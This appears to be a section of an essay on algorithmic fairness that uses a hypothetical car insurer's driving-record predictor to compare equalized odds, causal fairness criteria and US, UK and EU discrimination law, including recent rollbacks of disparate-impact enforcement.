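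**Lack of training.** Now suppose the poor drivers grew up in places where few people could afford proper lessons. They get worse records, have more accidents and are more likely to become disabled. Disability still has no effect on the flag, so the causal argument leads to the same conclusion as it does for carelessness. But the insurer is now charging people for something they had little chance to avoid and that has already left some of them disabled. Fleisher uses Hellman's idea of compounding injustice, which applies to decisions that add to the harm of an earlier wrong. If the lack of lessons was unjust, the surcharge compounds the injustice. But 140 of the 200 poor drivers aren't disabled, and the surcharge compounds the same injustice for those of them who have to pay it. So "discrimination against disabled people" isn't quite the right name for this wrong, which has more to do with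 poverty.

**Lack of adapted cars.** Suppose instead that people who are already disabled can't get cars with hand controls, and drive badly in the cars they can get. Disability now affects ability, rather than the other way round, and through ability it affects the flag, so the second premise of the causal argument is false. By Traag and Waltman's definitions, the gap is a disparity if the lack of adapted cars is unjustified, even though the insurer itself has no bias.

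**Segregated housing.** When an insurer uses postcodes, it can be unclear which way to draw the causal arrow between race and postcode. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, give the postcode as an example of a confounder that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Traag and Waltman discuss redlining, the American practice of refusing services to people in certain areas, and allow for a racial bias in who may live where. Race then affects the postcode, so using postcodes produces a racial disparity in insurance, even if their use is justified in itself. The causal argument excuses the gap only in Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram, but Traag and Waltman's is surely the better one where landlords and lenders kept people out of an area because of their race.

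**Uneven policing.** All the cases about ability assume that the record measures driving equally well for everyone. Imagine two districts, each with 20% poor drivers. In the lightly patrolled district, 10% of good drivers and 70% of poor ones have blemished records, as before. In the heavily patrolled district, the figures are 20% and 85%. Four fifths of Black drivers and one fifth of White drivers live in the heavily patrolled district, and race makes no other difference:

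| | Black drivers | White drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who will have an accident | 16% | 16% |
| Good drivers with a flag | 18% | 12% |
| Poor drivers with a flag | 82% | 73% |
| False positive rate | 27.1% | 20.7% |
| True positive rate | 50.0% | 42.5% |

It seems clearly wrong to excuse this gap. Somebody could use the causal argument to excuse it by drawing the case as confounding, with history affecting both a person's race and their district, and no arrow from race to the district or the record. But Black drivers drive as well as White drivers and have as many accidents, yet they get more flags at every level of ability. The gap disappears if we compare people within a district, but that doesn't justify it, because district is unrelated to how well anyone drives. The role of luck in outcomes doesn't justify it either, because the two groups contain equal shares of lucky poor drivers.

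The false positive gap here is only 6.4 points, compared with 23.4 in the original example, yet the original predictor is much easier to defend. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to how unfair it is. The argument from claims is mistaken because it considers only the gap, so it treats both the predictor that penalises carelessness and the one that relies on uneven policing as unfair. The mistake in the causal argument is to consider only whether the attribute is a cause.

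Hedden offers defenders of the causal argument a way to accept some of these intuitions. The unfairness may be real but lie outside the predictor, in society's background conditions or in how people use the predictions. Hedden's analogy is a congestion charge that falls hardest on poorer drivers, which a government could keep while cutting those drivers' income tax. Subsidised driving lessons would be a similar remedy for the lack of training. This defence is less convincing for uneven policing, because there the predictor's own input is faulty. An insurer can't blame society for a misleading record that it chose to rely on, especially if it could have adjusted for patrols or measured the driving directly.

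### Which paths are acceptable?

Several writers take a middle position between excusing all confounded gaps and condemning them all. They ask which of the causal paths behind a gap are acceptable.

Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case is an example. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If impaired sight causes poor driving, the predictor passes this test if we accept driving ability as a resolving variable, and fails if neither ability nor the record counts as one. If the outcome is the only resolving variable, the test becomes a causal relative of equalized odds, in which the attribute may influence the prediction only through the true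 outcome.

Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because it treats every causal path as suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. Their "benevolent" viewpoint accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy, such as a person's name. Both viewpoints consider only paths that follow the arrows from the attribute to the prediction. The original driving predictor therefore passes automatically, whether its poor drivers are careless or untrained. The predictor based on uneven policing also passes if we draw the district as a confounder. Resolving variables help us judge mediators, but they don't help us tell good confounders from bad ones.

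*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (Beigang, 2020) starts from a case much like the impaired-sight story. A transport department measures applicants' driving ability and predicts their accident rates to decide who gets a licence. Severe visual impairment lowers driving ability, so it changes the prediction. The department therefore violates counterfactual fairness, but few people would call its decision unfair.

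To explain why, Beigang draws on Eidelson's account of discrimination. Treating someone worse because of a perceived trait is discrimination in a neutral sense. It becomes wrongful when it fails to respect the person, for instance by not treating them as an individual. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of their religion, despite a secure job and good references, gives religion far more weight than it deserves. Beigang turns this into a limit on the size of the effect. Let

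$$\alpha_{Y|a}=\Pr(Y_a\mid A=a,X=x)-\Pr(Y_{a'}\mid A=a,X=x)$$

be the effect of the attribute on the outcome for people with features $x$, and define $\alpha_{\hat{Y}|a}$ in the same way for the prediction. *Causal relevance fairness* requires

$$\alpha_{\hat{Y}|a}\le\alpha_{Y|a}.$$

In words, the attribute may affect the prediction no more than it affects what the prediction is about. The driving example shows how this works:

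| | Disabled drivers minus others |
|---|---|
| Share who will have an accident | 13.3 points |
| Share with a flag | 26.7 points |
| Average risk score based on the record | 4.5 points |
| Average risk score based on ability itself | 13.3 points |

If impaired sight causes poor driving, these differences are average effects of the disability. The difference in flags exceeds the limit set by Beigang's criterion, but the difference in average risk scores stays within it. The same record can therefore satisfy or violate the criterion, depending on whether the insurer reports a risk score or a yes/no flag. In the original story, disability affects neither accidents nor predictions, so both sides of the criterion are zero and the predictor passes.

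The criterion does not depend on why the protected attribute affects the outcome. If disabled people drive badly because nobody sells them adapted cars, disability still has a real effect on accidents, and Beigang's limit lets the predictor reproduce all of it.

Plečko and Bareinboim require gaps caused by confounders to be justified. They split the difference between groups into direct, indirect and spurious (confounded) effects, and ask whether each falls under business necessity, a legal term for what a business needs to take into account. Effects that do must be exactly as large in the predictions as in the real outcomes, and all others must be zero.

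They apply this to COMPAS. In their model, age and sex are the confounders, and criminal history and the type of charge are mediators. They imagine a court that allows differences due to age and sex but nothing else. The figures give the contribution of each kind of path to the higher rates among non-White defendants:

| | Actual reoffending | COMPAS prediction | Allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
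| Direct | −0.1 points | 6.0 points | No | Fails |
| Indirect, through criminal history and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | No | Fails |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | Yes | Passes |

The spurious effect passes because the difference between 3.2 and 3.8 is small enough to be due to chance. Plečko and Bareinboim call their choice of what to allow arbitrary, and they tried others. Predictions differed least between the groups when they allowed nothing, and came closest to calibration within groups when they allowed both indirect and spurious differences.

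In the original driving story, the differences in the table above are wholly spurious. If driving ability is not a necessity, the insurer may not flag disabled drivers more often at all. If it is, the insurer may flag them 13.3 points more often, which is the difference in accidents. The flags differ by 26.7 points, so they fail either way. Scores based on the record also fail, because they differ by only 4.5 points, while scores based on ability itself would pass if ability counts as a necessity. This standard is demanding for any yes/no decision, but it matches the complaint that the flags double the real difference.

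It also deals well with uneven policing. Black and White drivers in that example have accidents equally often, but 30.8% of Black drivers are flagged, compared with 24.2% of White drivers. That 6.6-point difference is unacceptable whether or not the district is seen as a legitimate consideration. But the standard doesn't distinguish carelessness from lack of training. Plečko and Bareinboim leave it to the courts and society to decide which of them a business may hold against people.

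### Unequal error rates as evidence

Fleisher argues that a violation of equalized odds is evidence of unfairness, as fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt, so perhaps it is a mistake to treat the criterion as a definitive test. Fingerprints can mislead, since an innocent person may have left them and a guilty one may have worn gloves. On this view, counterexamples like Hedden's coins don't undermine equalized odds, because evidence can be fallible.

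Whether a gap is evidence of discrimination depends on what else we know. Fleisher recommends working out what results a fair system would produce in the circumstances and comparing them with the actual results. For example, a court might offer free anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men are more likely to be violent, so an accurate system will offer more needless counselling to men. We expect this of a fair system, and nobody has much reason to object. Similarly, if we already know that the disabled drivers include more bad drivers and that the record measures ability equally well in both groups, we should expect a fair predictor to fail equalized odds, so we learn nothing new when a predictor fails it.

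In the COMPAS case, by contrast, Fleisher takes the higher rate of rearrest among Black defendants to be in itself evidence of injustice, the result of unequal economic opportunities, biased arrests or, most likely, both. The same inference would be much weaker for the drivers. Bad driving can disable people, so an unequal accident rate may have an innocent explanation.

Whether a gap counts as evidence of discrimination therefore depends mostly on background assumptions, which is risky. The insurer in the policing example could say it expects a gap because Black drivers drive worse, and an auditor who believed this would dismiss good evidence of unfairness. The auditor has to check the explanation, for instance by observing how people in both districts drive.

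Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, makes the more modest claim that equalized odds is useful for detecting a disparity but cannot explain it, even with unlimited data. In Suk's example from educational testing, group membership may affect answers to a test question through ability, which is acceptable because the test is supposed to measure ability. If it also affects the answers of equally able people, the question itself is unfair. Simple comparisons mix these two effects with any confounding.

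A driving record is like such a test. It is a bad measure of driving if heavy patrols in one district blemish the records of equally good drivers. But if other factors affect the record only through driving ability, it is a sound measure, whatever we think about how people came to drive badly. Suk adds that this reasoning works only if the causal diagram is right and someone has justified the paths it treats as acceptable. For a gap like the drivers', Suk's description seems safer than Fleisher's, because until someone has explained the gap, we can't tell whether a fair predictor would also have produced it, or therefore whether it is evidence of unfairness.

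### Can we separate race from its confounders?

The discussion so far assumes that a protected attribute is separate from its confounders. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny this for sex and race. They hold that social relations and meanings constitute these categories, rather than a shared physical trait or ancestry. A diagram with arrows from sex to other variables represents sex as a separate force acting on the world. They think this gets the nature of sex wrong, and that models for detecting discrimination must also include *constitutive* relations, which show what makes up a category rather than what it causes.

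If they are right, the causal argument faces a serious problem when the attribute is race. Suppose that living in segregated and heavily policed areas is part of what it is to be Black in a particular society. The area would then be part of race rather than a confounder, so an insurer could no longer say that its flags reflect the area and not race.

Defenders of causal models have mostly answered an older objection, "no causation without manipulation", which holds that race can't be a cause because nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. *The Fairness Field Guide* reports Pearl and Kusner's answer that we can reason about such a change in theory even if we can't carry it out. Traag and Waltman agree, and would ask what would have happened if a White person had been Black. They admit that this is hard to spell out. For example, if we imagine a man as a woman, it isn't clear whether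 we should also change his clothes and hair. But they see the same difficulty with ordinary variables. We can't easily imagine a more interdisciplinary version of a scientific paper without also changing its topic or style, and nobody concludes from this that research on interdisciplinarity is pointless.

They also point out that if clothing is part of gender, its influence is part of gender's direct effect, and if it isn't, clothing is a mediator. The total effect is the same either way, so how we classify clothing doesn't change a finding of disparity, though it may change a finding of bias.

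This works for mediators but not for confounders. The influence of the area where people live counts toward the effect of race if the area is part of what race is, but not if it is a confounder. Unlike with mediators, this choice changes the total effect, and with it whether the gap is discrimination. The reply shows that we can reason about race as a cause, but not where race ends and its confounders begin.

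Kilbertus and colleagues avoid some of the problem by studying proxies instead. It is hard to say what changing an applicant's race would mean, but anyone can change the name on an application and see whether the decision changes. This is a clear test for discrimination by name. The test doesn't help with a confounder like the area, where no single item on the form carries the influence of race.

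The objection is much weaker against the original driving example. A driver disabled in a crash existed before the disability, with the same driving ability and record, and we can easily imagine the same driver surviving the crash unhurt. Bad driving isn't part of being disabled, since many bad drivers have never been hurt and many disabled people drive well or not at all. So in this example the confounder, bad driving, is separate from the attribute, disability.

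On the social model of disability, which many disabled activists hold, an injury from the crash is only an impairment. It becomes a disability because of how society responds, for example by not providing cars that people with the impairment can drive. The lack of adapted cars is then part of the disability, and an insurer that charges people for driving badly in unsuitable cars is charging them for being disabled. But the bad driving that led to the crash came before the injury, and the social model gives no reason to count it as part of the disability.

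## What discrimination law asks about the cause of a disparity

The claim that a confounded gap isn't discrimination usually depends on whether the protected attribute caused the treatment. Courts often ask instead whether a policy caused one group to do worse than another. These questions have different answers for the original driving predictor. Disability doesn't cause any driver to be flagged, but the insurer's policy of surcharging drivers with blemished records does cause disabled drivers to pay surcharges more often than others, since nobody would pay one without the policy.

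### Treatment and impact in the United States

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. In a disparate-treatment case, the plaintiff must prove discriminatory intent or motive. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff challenges a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and has no legitimate rationale, regardless of intent. An insurer that never looks at disability and only wants to predict accidents has not committed disparate treatment, whether bad driving causes disability or the reverse.

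The leading recent case on disparate impact concerns housing. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a complaint that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing to Black inner-city areas and too few to White suburbs. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were White, and for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. By five votes to four, the justices held that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The opinion describes a procedure with three steps, taken from a federal regulation:

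1. The plaintiff shows that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

The majority wrote that a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail at the first step if the plaintiff can't point to a policy that causes the disparity. It called this a "robust causality requirement". The requirement is meant to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create, and to keep them from adopting racial quotas to avoid lawsuits.

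It is unclear what this means for a confounded predictor. On a lenient reading, the insurer's policy causes the disparity because the surcharges would disappear without it. On a strict reading, the policy doesn't cause the disparity because the insurer didn't make bad drivers more common among disabled people.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took something close to the strict view in *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019). Landlords around Dallas refused tenants who paid with federal housing vouchers, and most voucher holders there were Black. The court found no robust causation, partly because the complaint didn't show that the landlords' policy was the reason most voucher holders were Black. Under that reasoning, a plaintiff could almost never challenge a predictor whose inputs reflect pre-existing differences. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading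 for Housing Justice*, objects that the causation requirement has produced an analysis "devoid of history" that overlooks the continuing harm of segregation.

The Texas case ended the same way. When it returned to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the court found in *Inclusive Communities Project Inc v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs* (2016) that the plaintiff had failed at the first step, which it described as "more onerous" than before.

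### Does the case support splitting the gap by path?

Zhang and Bareinboim cite the Supreme Court's decision to support splitting an error-rate gap by causal path. They are right that the gap alone doesn't establish liability and that the plaintiff needs causal evidence. They cite the decision as authority on Title VII, the employment law, but the Court decided it under the Fair Housing Act. The difference matters little because Title VII also requires the plaintiff to identify a practice that causes the disparity.

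The bigger difficulty is that their method traces how the protected attribute is connected to the prediction, while the Court asked how the defendant's policy is connected to the disparity. In the original driving story, their formula classifies the whole gap as spurious, and a reader could easily conclude that the insurer has nothing to answer for. But neither reading of robust causality separates confounders from mediators. On the lenient reading, the insurer must answer for the gap because its policy produces the surcharges. On the strict reading it need not, but neither would an insurer whose customers drove badly *because* of impaired sight, since it caused neither their impairment nor their driving.

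Splitting the disparity into its causal parts may still help a plaintiff show which input produces it. The direct part comes fairly close to disparate treatment, though a court would look for a motive as well as a direct causal path.

### Enforcement since April 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rule against disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give such enforcement low priority, to review pending cases and existing court settlements, and to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on the subject.

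Agencies then began to rewrite their own rules. A final rule from the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin, but not disability, in federally funded programmes. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private plaintiffs from enforcing those regulations, and the change ended the government's own enforcement. The Department of Transportation made the same change, as did the education and health departments in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

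The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its lending rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, 2026, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Fair housing groups sued over the rule in Washington in May (Casey, 2026, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

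The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The federal housing department proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the subject to the courts (HUD, 2026).

None of this repeals a statute. The text of Title VII still provides for disparate-impact liability, and the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act still binds lower courts, so private plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under both. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) warns mortgage lenders that the risk of such claims remains "very much alive" and adds that state laws are unaffected.

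None of these housing, employment and credit statutes covers car insurance, so applying their tests to the driving predictor illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show what would happen to a real motor insurer.

### Indirect discrimination in the United Kingdom

British law is clearer about causes. Under the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably *because of* a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying to everyone a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts people with the characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

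In *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), the UK Supreme Court decided two appeals about how much a claimant has to explain about the cause of a disparity.

Mr Essop was one of 49 Home Office employees who had failed a test they needed to pass for promotion. The pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the White rate, and the pass rate of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate. Nobody knew why the rates differed. The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to show the reason. The Supreme Court held that they needed to show only that the test caused the disadvantage, both for the group and for themselves.

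Mr Naeem was an imam who worked as a prison chaplain. Pay rose with length of service, and when he joined, it took 17 years to get from the bottom of the pay scale to the top. The Prison Service had no salaried Muslim chaplains before 2002, because it thought there were too few Muslim prisoners to justify employing them. In 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average, compared with £33,811 for Christian chaplains. A Christian chaplain who had started on the same day as a Muslim chaplain and received the same appraisals would have earned the same.

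The Court of Appeal had rejected the claim because the later start dates didn't reflect anything peculiar to Muslims. The Supreme Court held that this "cannot be right", since the same could be said of almost any reason for a disadvantage. Doing most of the childcare isn't peculiar to women, for instance, yet courts accept that rewarding length of service can disadvantage women who have taken career breaks. Lady Hale wrote in the judgment that direct discrimination requires a causal link between the characteristic and the treatment, while indirect discrimination requires one between the practice and the disadvantage. The reason for the disadvantage needn't be unlawful or within the employer's control.

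In Mr Naeem's case, length of service was strictly a mediator rather than a confounder, because being Muslim affected when a chaplain could get a salaried post, and the start date affected pay. The disparity in Mr Essop's case could more easily have a non-causal explanation. Perhaps the ablest older staff had already won promotion, so the older people still taking the test were weaker than their age group as a whole. Age would then have had no effect on anyone's score. On the court's reasoning, this explanation would not defeat the claim at the first stage.

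The same applies to the driving predictor. The practice is the surcharge for a blemished record, which 46% of disabled drivers pay, compared with 19.3% of the others. At this stage, it doesn't matter whether disability explains the bad records. The relevant gap is the one among all the drivers, rather than the gap in error rates, because the court held that the comparison should generally include everyone the practice affects. An insurer therefore couldn't disprove the disadvantage by comparing only drivers of equal ability.

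The insurer might have a better answer to individual claimants. The Home Office worried that people who failed the test for unrelated reasons could win by relying on the claims of others. The court replied that an employer may show that a particular candidate failed through their own conduct, such as not preparing or going to the wrong place, in which case the test did them no harm. If bad driving counts as such conduct, this argument would defeat the claims of 42 of the 46 flagged disabled drivers, leaving only those of the four good drivers. The argument fits drivers who speed much better than drivers who could never afford lessons. It is strained even for those who speed, because the conduct in the court's examples kept the test from measuring the candidates' skills, whereas the driving record measures exactly what the insurer wants to know.

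British law can also treat a perfect stand-in for a protected characteristic as the characteristic itself. Lady Hale cites an earlier case in which a council discriminated directly by using state retirement age, which then corresponded exactly with sex. A British court might well also find direct discrimination in Zhang and Bareinboim's classifier based on a trait that always coincides with race, although the trait's effect counts as spurious under their method. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, finds that definitions of a proxy depend on correlation, causation or intention, and the rule in the retirement-age case depends on correlation alone. The driving record is far from an exact match for disability, since 54% of disabled drivers have a clean one.

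### Discrimination arising from disability

Disabled people in Britain can also bring a claim under section 15 of the Equality Act, which covers unfavourable treatment because of something that arises *in consequence of* a person's disability, again unless the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The claim does not require a comparison between groups. For example, an employer who dismisses someone for long absences caused by an illness treats them unfavourably because of the absences, which arise from the illness.

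Of the tests here, only this one depends on the direction of causation between disability and driving. If impaired sight makes somebody drive badly, their poor driving record arises in consequence of their disability, and the insurer has to justify the surcharge. If bad driving led to the disability, the record doesn't arise from the disability, and the claim fails.

| Does the insurer have a case to answer? | Poor driving causes disability | Impaired sight causes poor driving |
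|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US), direct discrimination (UK) | No | No |
| Disparate impact (US), lenient reading of causation | Yes | Yes |
| Disparate impact (US), strict reading | No | No |
| Indirect discrimination (UK) | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination arising from disability (UK) | No | Yes |

The two stories produce the same table of drivers, so a section 15 claimant can't use the insurer's statistics to show which is true. But the claim concerns one person, which makes it easier to prove than a causal diagram for a thousand drivers. The claimant can produce medical records and the dates of their offences. The insurer has a defence if it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know. A predictor that uses only driving records makes that defence easier to raise.

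### Justifying the flags

A practice that gives an employer a case to answer can still be lawful if the employer can justify it. In US employment law, the defence is business necessity, which lets an employer keep a requirement that reasonably measures job performance, even if it disadvantages one group. The British equivalent is proportionality. Lady Hale stressed that there is "no shame" in having to justify a practice, and that there may be very good reasons for it, such as the fitness firefighters need.

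Mr Naeem won the argument about causes but lost his appeal at this stage. The employment tribunal had accepted the old pay scale as part of an orderly move to a shorter one, even though it found that chaplains needed at most six years to become fully proficient. An appeal tribunal suggested ways to help him sooner, such as backdating his service. The Supreme Court agreed that a tribunal must consider obvious or suggested alternatives, but held that appeal judges could not do the tribunal's fact-finding for it.

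The driving insurer's justification looks strong, because drivers with blemished records have more accidents than those with clean ones, both among disabled drivers and among others. The size of the surcharge is harder to defend. Flagged drivers have about 2.4 times the accident risk of the rest, so charging them four times as much would exceed the difference in risk, and a smaller surcharge would be an obvious alternative with less impact on disabled people. Measuring ability itself would strengthen the insurer's justification, but it would not be such an alternative because it would widen the disparity.

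Schedule 3 of the Equality Act also permits what would otherwise be disability discrimination in insurance if the insurer relies on information that is relevant to the risk and comes from a source on which it is reasonable to rely, and if acting on it is reasonable. A driving record probably qualifies, and statistics about disability itself might too. The insurer that added disability to its model and flagged every disabled driver discriminated directly, but its accident figures were correct. Its liability would depend on whether it was reasonable to surcharge 36 good drivers with clean records because of other people's accidents.

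The Americans with Disabilities Act has a similar exemption, which lets insurers classify risks in ways consistent with state law as long as they don't use it as a subterfuge to evade the Act. By contrast, the EU's Court of Justice in 2011 struck down the exemption that had let insurers set premiums by sex, so insurers there can't do this even with good statistics.

### Different thresholds for different groups

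Adjusting a predictor to meet equalized odds usually means treating people differently by group. When the groups are racial, this turns a possible disparate-impact problem into a likely disparate-treatment one. Title VII expressly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the Texas case, the US Supreme Court told lower courts to prefer race-neutral remedies and warned that racial targets or quotas might raise constitutional questions. The Department of Justice goes further, arguing that disparate-impact liability itself pushes organisations into "racial balancing". Under British law, separate racial thresholds would be direct discrimination, which a business cannot justify as proportionate.

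Disability is different because the law protects only disabled people. Under the Equality Act, someone who isn't disabled can't claim direct disability discrimination merely because disabled people are treated better. The Americans with Disabilities Act also rules out claims of discrimination for not having a disability. So the 114 non-disabled drivers who were newly flagged when the insurer repaired its predictor would have no claim for disability discrimination.

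They might have a complaint under insurance law instead. US states generally prohibit "unfairly discriminatory" rates, which here means charging different prices to people with similar expected costs. A surcharge that depends on a random draw among drivers with the same clean record is hard to reconcile with that rule.

If a flag instead brings free driving lessons, the same repair takes lessons away from disabled drivers because they are disabled, which looks like direct discrimination in Britain. The insurance exemption probably wouldn't apply, because a random draw isn't information about risk. Whether enforcing equalized odds is lawful can therefore depend on whether a flag is a burden or a benefit, even though the criterion is the same in both cases.

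### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, and to take appropriate measures against them. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act doesn't require equal error rates, so a developer might have to disclose an error-rate gap without having to close it. It also doesn't specify a statistical test of fairness or how to handle confounders, so whether a gap caused by confounding is discrimination depends on existing discrimination law. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance.

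American rules that specify a statistic tend to use selection rates. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish audits comparing selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. Federal guidelines on employee selection from 1978 treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

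The four-fifths rule works badly on the driving examples. Suppose an employer hires only drivers with clean records, and the two groups in the original table are ethnic groups. One group's selection rate is 67% of the other's, which fails the rule. In the uneven policing example, the ratio is 91%, which passes, although that predictor is much harder to defend.

A 2021 Colorado insurance statute comes closer to a test of why groups differ. It covers outside data, such as credit scores and shopping habits, and treats their use as unfair discrimination if a protected group suffers a disproportionately bad outcome that goes beyond the data's reasonable connection with insurance losses and costs. A driving record is probably too traditional to count as outside data, but the test is easy to apply to it. Premiums proportional to the record-based risk scores would pass, because disabled drivers would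 pay for about 20 accidents and have 28. A flat surcharge might fail if it were large enough to charge them for more accidents than they have. The result is the same whether bad driving caused the disabilities or impaired sight caused the bad driving, because the test compares a group's premiums with the cost of insuring it.
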